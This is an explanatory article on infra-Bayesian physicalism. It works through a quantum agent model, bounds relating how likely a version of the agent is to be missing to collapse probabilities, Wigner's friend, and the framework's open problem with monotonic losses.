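With probabilities, a distribution over (γ, α, φ) is tested against every function s that relabels the computational worlds. The test replaces each γ with s(γ), deletes the cases where s(γ) isn't in α, and drops α from what remains. The distribution passes if the result belongs to the original belief for every s.

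The agent looks for copies by asking whether the universe runs the program "what my code does after seeing history h". If it does, some version of the agent has seen h. The transform records only whether the program runs, not where or how many times, so two duplicates with exactly the same history count once. The trillion identical lottery winners in Yudkowsky's story would also count once.

### An agent with a memory tape

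*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an online post by Yegreg, applies the transform to a small quantum agent. The agent has a memory tape and a policy that assigns an action to each series of observations. At each step, it measures its environment, writes the observation and its action on the tape, and acts. The agent and environment together evolve unitarily, so the wave function never collapses.

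The agent is completely uncertain about its own policy. For each policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities of the results of every possible measurement on the agent and its environment together. Many of these measurements are incompatible, and quantum theory has no joint distribution for their results. The post therefore includes every joint distribution that matches the Born probabilities for each measurement. A physical state in this model is a list of results, one for every possible measurement.

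The obvious hope is that the transform reproduces what collapse predicts. In particular, two claims seem natural:

- The highest probability that a given version of the agent is missing equals the probability, under collapse, that its history doesn't occur.
- It is always possible that only one version of the agent exists.

Both are false in general. The claims concern missing versions because the highest probability that a version exists is always 1, since it is always possible that a hidden machine is running the program.

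### A qubit with two copies

The counterexample uses one qubit in the state |+⟩ and one observation. The agent sees 0 or 1 and then writes a 0 or a 1 as its action, which has no effect on the qubit. Call a policy ab if it does a after seeing 0 and b after seeing 1. Write |0,a⟩ for the state in which the qubit is 0 and the tape records "saw 0, did a". The policy ab produces the state

(|0,a⟩ + |1,b⟩)/√2.

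Suppose the agent's policy is 00. The version that saw 0 exists if the physical state rules out every policy that would have done 1 after seeing 0. Those policies are 10 and 11. Now consider a measurement that tests for the state

v = (3|0,0⟩ − |0,1⟩ + |1,0⟩ + |1,1⟩)/√12.

The amplitudes of v cancel for policies 10 and 11, so neither can ever pass the test. For policy 00, the overlap is 4/√24, which gives a probability of ⅔:

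| Result of the test | Policy 00 | Policy 10 | Policy 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | ⅔ | 0 | 0 |
| Fail | ⅓ | 1 | 1 |

A pass anywhere in the list of results rules out policies 10 and 11, and the version that saw 0 must then exist. The probability that that version is missing is therefore at most ⅓. Under collapse, the agent fails to see 0 half the time, so the claim of exact agreement is false. Other measurements lower the limit to 1 − √3/2, or about 0.134.

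For both versions to exist, the physical state must rule out every policy except 00. The post uses a measurement with three results:

| Result | Policy 00 | Policy 01 | Policy 10 | Policy 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Second | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Third | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |

Policy 00 always gives the first result. The other policies together can account for at most ¼ + ¼ of that, so with a probability of at least ½, only policy 00 fits and both versions exist. The figure of 0.134 gives a stronger bound. By symmetry, each version is missing with a probability of at most 0.134, so both exist with a probability of at least 1 − 2 × 0.134, or about 0.73.

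This depends on how many actions the agent has. With N actions, the best test of the same kind as v passes with probability N/(2N − 1) under the agent's own policy, which is ⅔ for two actions but only 0.53 for ten. With ten actions, the test therefore can't rule out a probability of up to 0.47 that the version that saw 0 is missing, which is close to the collapse value of ½. The post suggests that both claims may become true in the limit of many actions, but doesn't prove it. An agent with many actions might therefore have only one version.

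### What holds in general

Although exact agreement fails, the collapse probability still limits the answer. Suppose an event, such as "the agent saw mostly 0s", has probability p under collapse. The highest probability m that no version of the agent experiences the event satisfies

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ m ≤ 1 − p.

The upper limit comes from reading the tape, and the lower one from how well any measurement can distinguish two policies that differ only in what they do if the event occurs. The quantum states for two such policies overlap by at least 1 − p, so an unlikely event makes them hard to tell apart. For various values of p, the limits are:

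| Collapse probability p | Lowest possible m | Highest possible m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.986 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.859 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

If an event is very unlikely under collapse, it is almost certainly possible for no version of the agent to experience it. For the 900 qubits with Born weights of ⅓ and ⅔, the chance of seeing at least 450 zeros is less than 10⁻²³, so m is within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. The model doesn't require any versions with such misleading records, whereas in the usual many-worlds picture they all exist, with tiny weights.

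This agreement is weaker than it may sound. Because of the square root, an event with a collapse probability of one in 10,000 could be guaranteed to occur with a probability of about one in 70. The model also allows the misleading versions to be absent but never requires it.

The post also finds that the highest probability that a version of the agent is missing at one time can be lower than the highest probability that all its continuations are missing later. Loosely speaking, a branch can disappear, which never happens in Everett's picture.

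### Do the copies change what the agent should do?

The framework uses a loss to measure how bad each outcome is, and the agent needs this to choose a policy. When several versions of the agent exist, Kosoy and Appel's construction finds the loss in each version's worst possible future, then takes the smallest of these losses. They chose the minimum rather than a sum because it seemed less extreme.

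Suppose the agent loses nothing if it sees 0 and loses 1 if it sees 1. Under collapse, the expected loss is ½. In the quantum model, the agent is more optimistic than an ordinary gambler because it suffers a loss only if the version that saw 0 is missing. Its worst-case expected loss is about 0.134.

If the agent repeats the measurement and its actions never change the qubit, the first result determines every later one. Over 1,000 steps, the collapse calculation gives an expected loss of 500 and the model gives about 134, a difference that does not disappear with more steps.

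The post proves that the best achievable losses under the two approaches grow at the same rate if the agent measures its environment completely and can eventually get from any observed state to any other. A bad start is then never permanent, and the difference between the losses becomes negligible as a share of the running time. Over the long run, a policy that is optimal under collapse is also close to optimal in the model, and vice versa. This is because, with many steps, total losses far below the best expected value become very unlikely under collapse, so by the limits on m, the agent can't count on a version that gets so lucky.

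Wigner's friend should act differently depending on the approach. In Baumann and Brukner's *Wigner's Friend as a Rational Agent* (2019), the friend can work out that it would be irrational to update only on events inside the laboratory and ignore information available outside. The post adds a decision to this scenario. The friend measures a spin and writes down an action, and Wigner then tests the whole laboratory.

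Suppose Wigner's test has three possible results. "Plus" and "minus" refer to the sign between the two terms when the friend does action 0 in both, and "other" covers everything else. The post's example works the same way as the one here, with a loss of 0 for "plus", 1 for "other" and 10 for "minus":

| Friend's policy | Expected loss if the friend's measurement causes a collapse | Expected loss if the laboratory evolves unitarily |
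|---|---|---|
| Always do 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Always do 1 | 1 | 1 |

A friend who believes in collapse should always do 1, to avoid any risk of "minus". A friend who uses unitary evolution should always do 0, because "plus" is then certain. The bridge transform gives the same answer as the unitary calculation, since the version of Wigner who sees "plus" is certain to exist if the friend always does 0. The friend can choose without first deciding whether its own observation was final.

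### Does the second copy last?

Defenders of the framework have given two accounts of how many copies there are. According to a review published with the quantum post, several versions of the agent can coexist in different branches, though not every branch is realised. If decoherence occurs, every version's statistical tests converge on the collapse probabilities. The other account, given in an online discussion, is that an agent normally has just one copy. It has several only briefly, while someone is reversing decoherence and making branches interfere. On that account, the other branches of the quantum state are steps in a calculation and don't exist physically. A mind running on a quantum computer could have several copies in this way, but a person can't with any foreseeable technology.

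The accounts conflict as descriptions of the post's model. In the counterexample, both versions exist with a probability of at least 0.73 right after an ordinary measurement, and nobody reverses anything. Adding decoherence to the model leaves all the limits the same, because the quantum states for two policies overlap exactly as much as before even if stray photons carry off records of the observation.

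The accounts can agree if the physical state includes fewer measurements, for example only what someone would find by reading the tape. Under policy 00, half the time the tape reads "saw 0, did 0", and nothing then depends on what the agent would have done after seeing 1, so the version that saw 1 can be missing. The other half of the time, the version that saw 0 can be missing. Both of the failed claims are now true. Each version can be missing with probability ½, as under collapse, and it is always possible that only one exists.

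So the second copy comes entirely from measurements like v, which involve both terms of the superposition at once. Once decoherence has spread records through the environment, nobody can carry out such a measurement, so a single copy is enough if only feasible measurements count. An outside controller with a sealed laboratory can carry them out, and the friend may then have two copies until the controller merges them. Counting only feasible measurements would therefore match the discussion's account. But the post includes every measurement that quantum theory allows, feasible or not, and defining "feasible" would bring back the problem of defining a branch. The accounts might also agree when the number of actions is large, if the post's conjecture is right.

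The number of copies the agent counts therefore depends partly on which questions about the world it chooses to include in its model. These choices don't change what it would read on its own tape, and the limits on measuring itself still apply.

### What the framework still lacks

The quantum model doesn't fully solve the problem it was meant to address. It starts by dividing the world into an agent and an environment, and its laws of motion include the agent's policy directly. In a realistic version, the agent would have to locate itself in a description that includes neither this division nor its policy. The post suggests that this needs a "theory of origin", an account of how the agent's program came to affect the physical world. One could measure how much the world would change if the policy changed, and prefer explanations in which the connection between the two isn't contrived, but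 nobody has formalised this yet.

The definition of the bridge transform may also change. The transform tests a distribution against every possible relabelling of the computational worlds, including ones that don't correspond to anything natural about programs, and the post says this doesn't feel fully principled. The post's main results might still hold under a different definition, but that would need checking.

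A more serious difficulty is about values. The original framework requires losses to be monotonic, which means that running an additional computation can never make things worse. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. Write L(red) for its loss if only the version in the red room exists, and similarly for the rest. The rule requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

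The agent must therefore consider it at least as good for both versions to exist as for either to exist alone, however unpleasant the green room is. For a selfish agent of this kind, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy can never be bad. Many people would disagree, since they can imagine lives worse than death and would not want a copy of themselves to live one. Kosoy calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework.

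*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement with new definitions. An agent could then want fewer copies of itself, or object to some of them. The quantum results rely on the older definitions, and according to the review of the quantum post, someone still has to check whether the results hold under the new ones.
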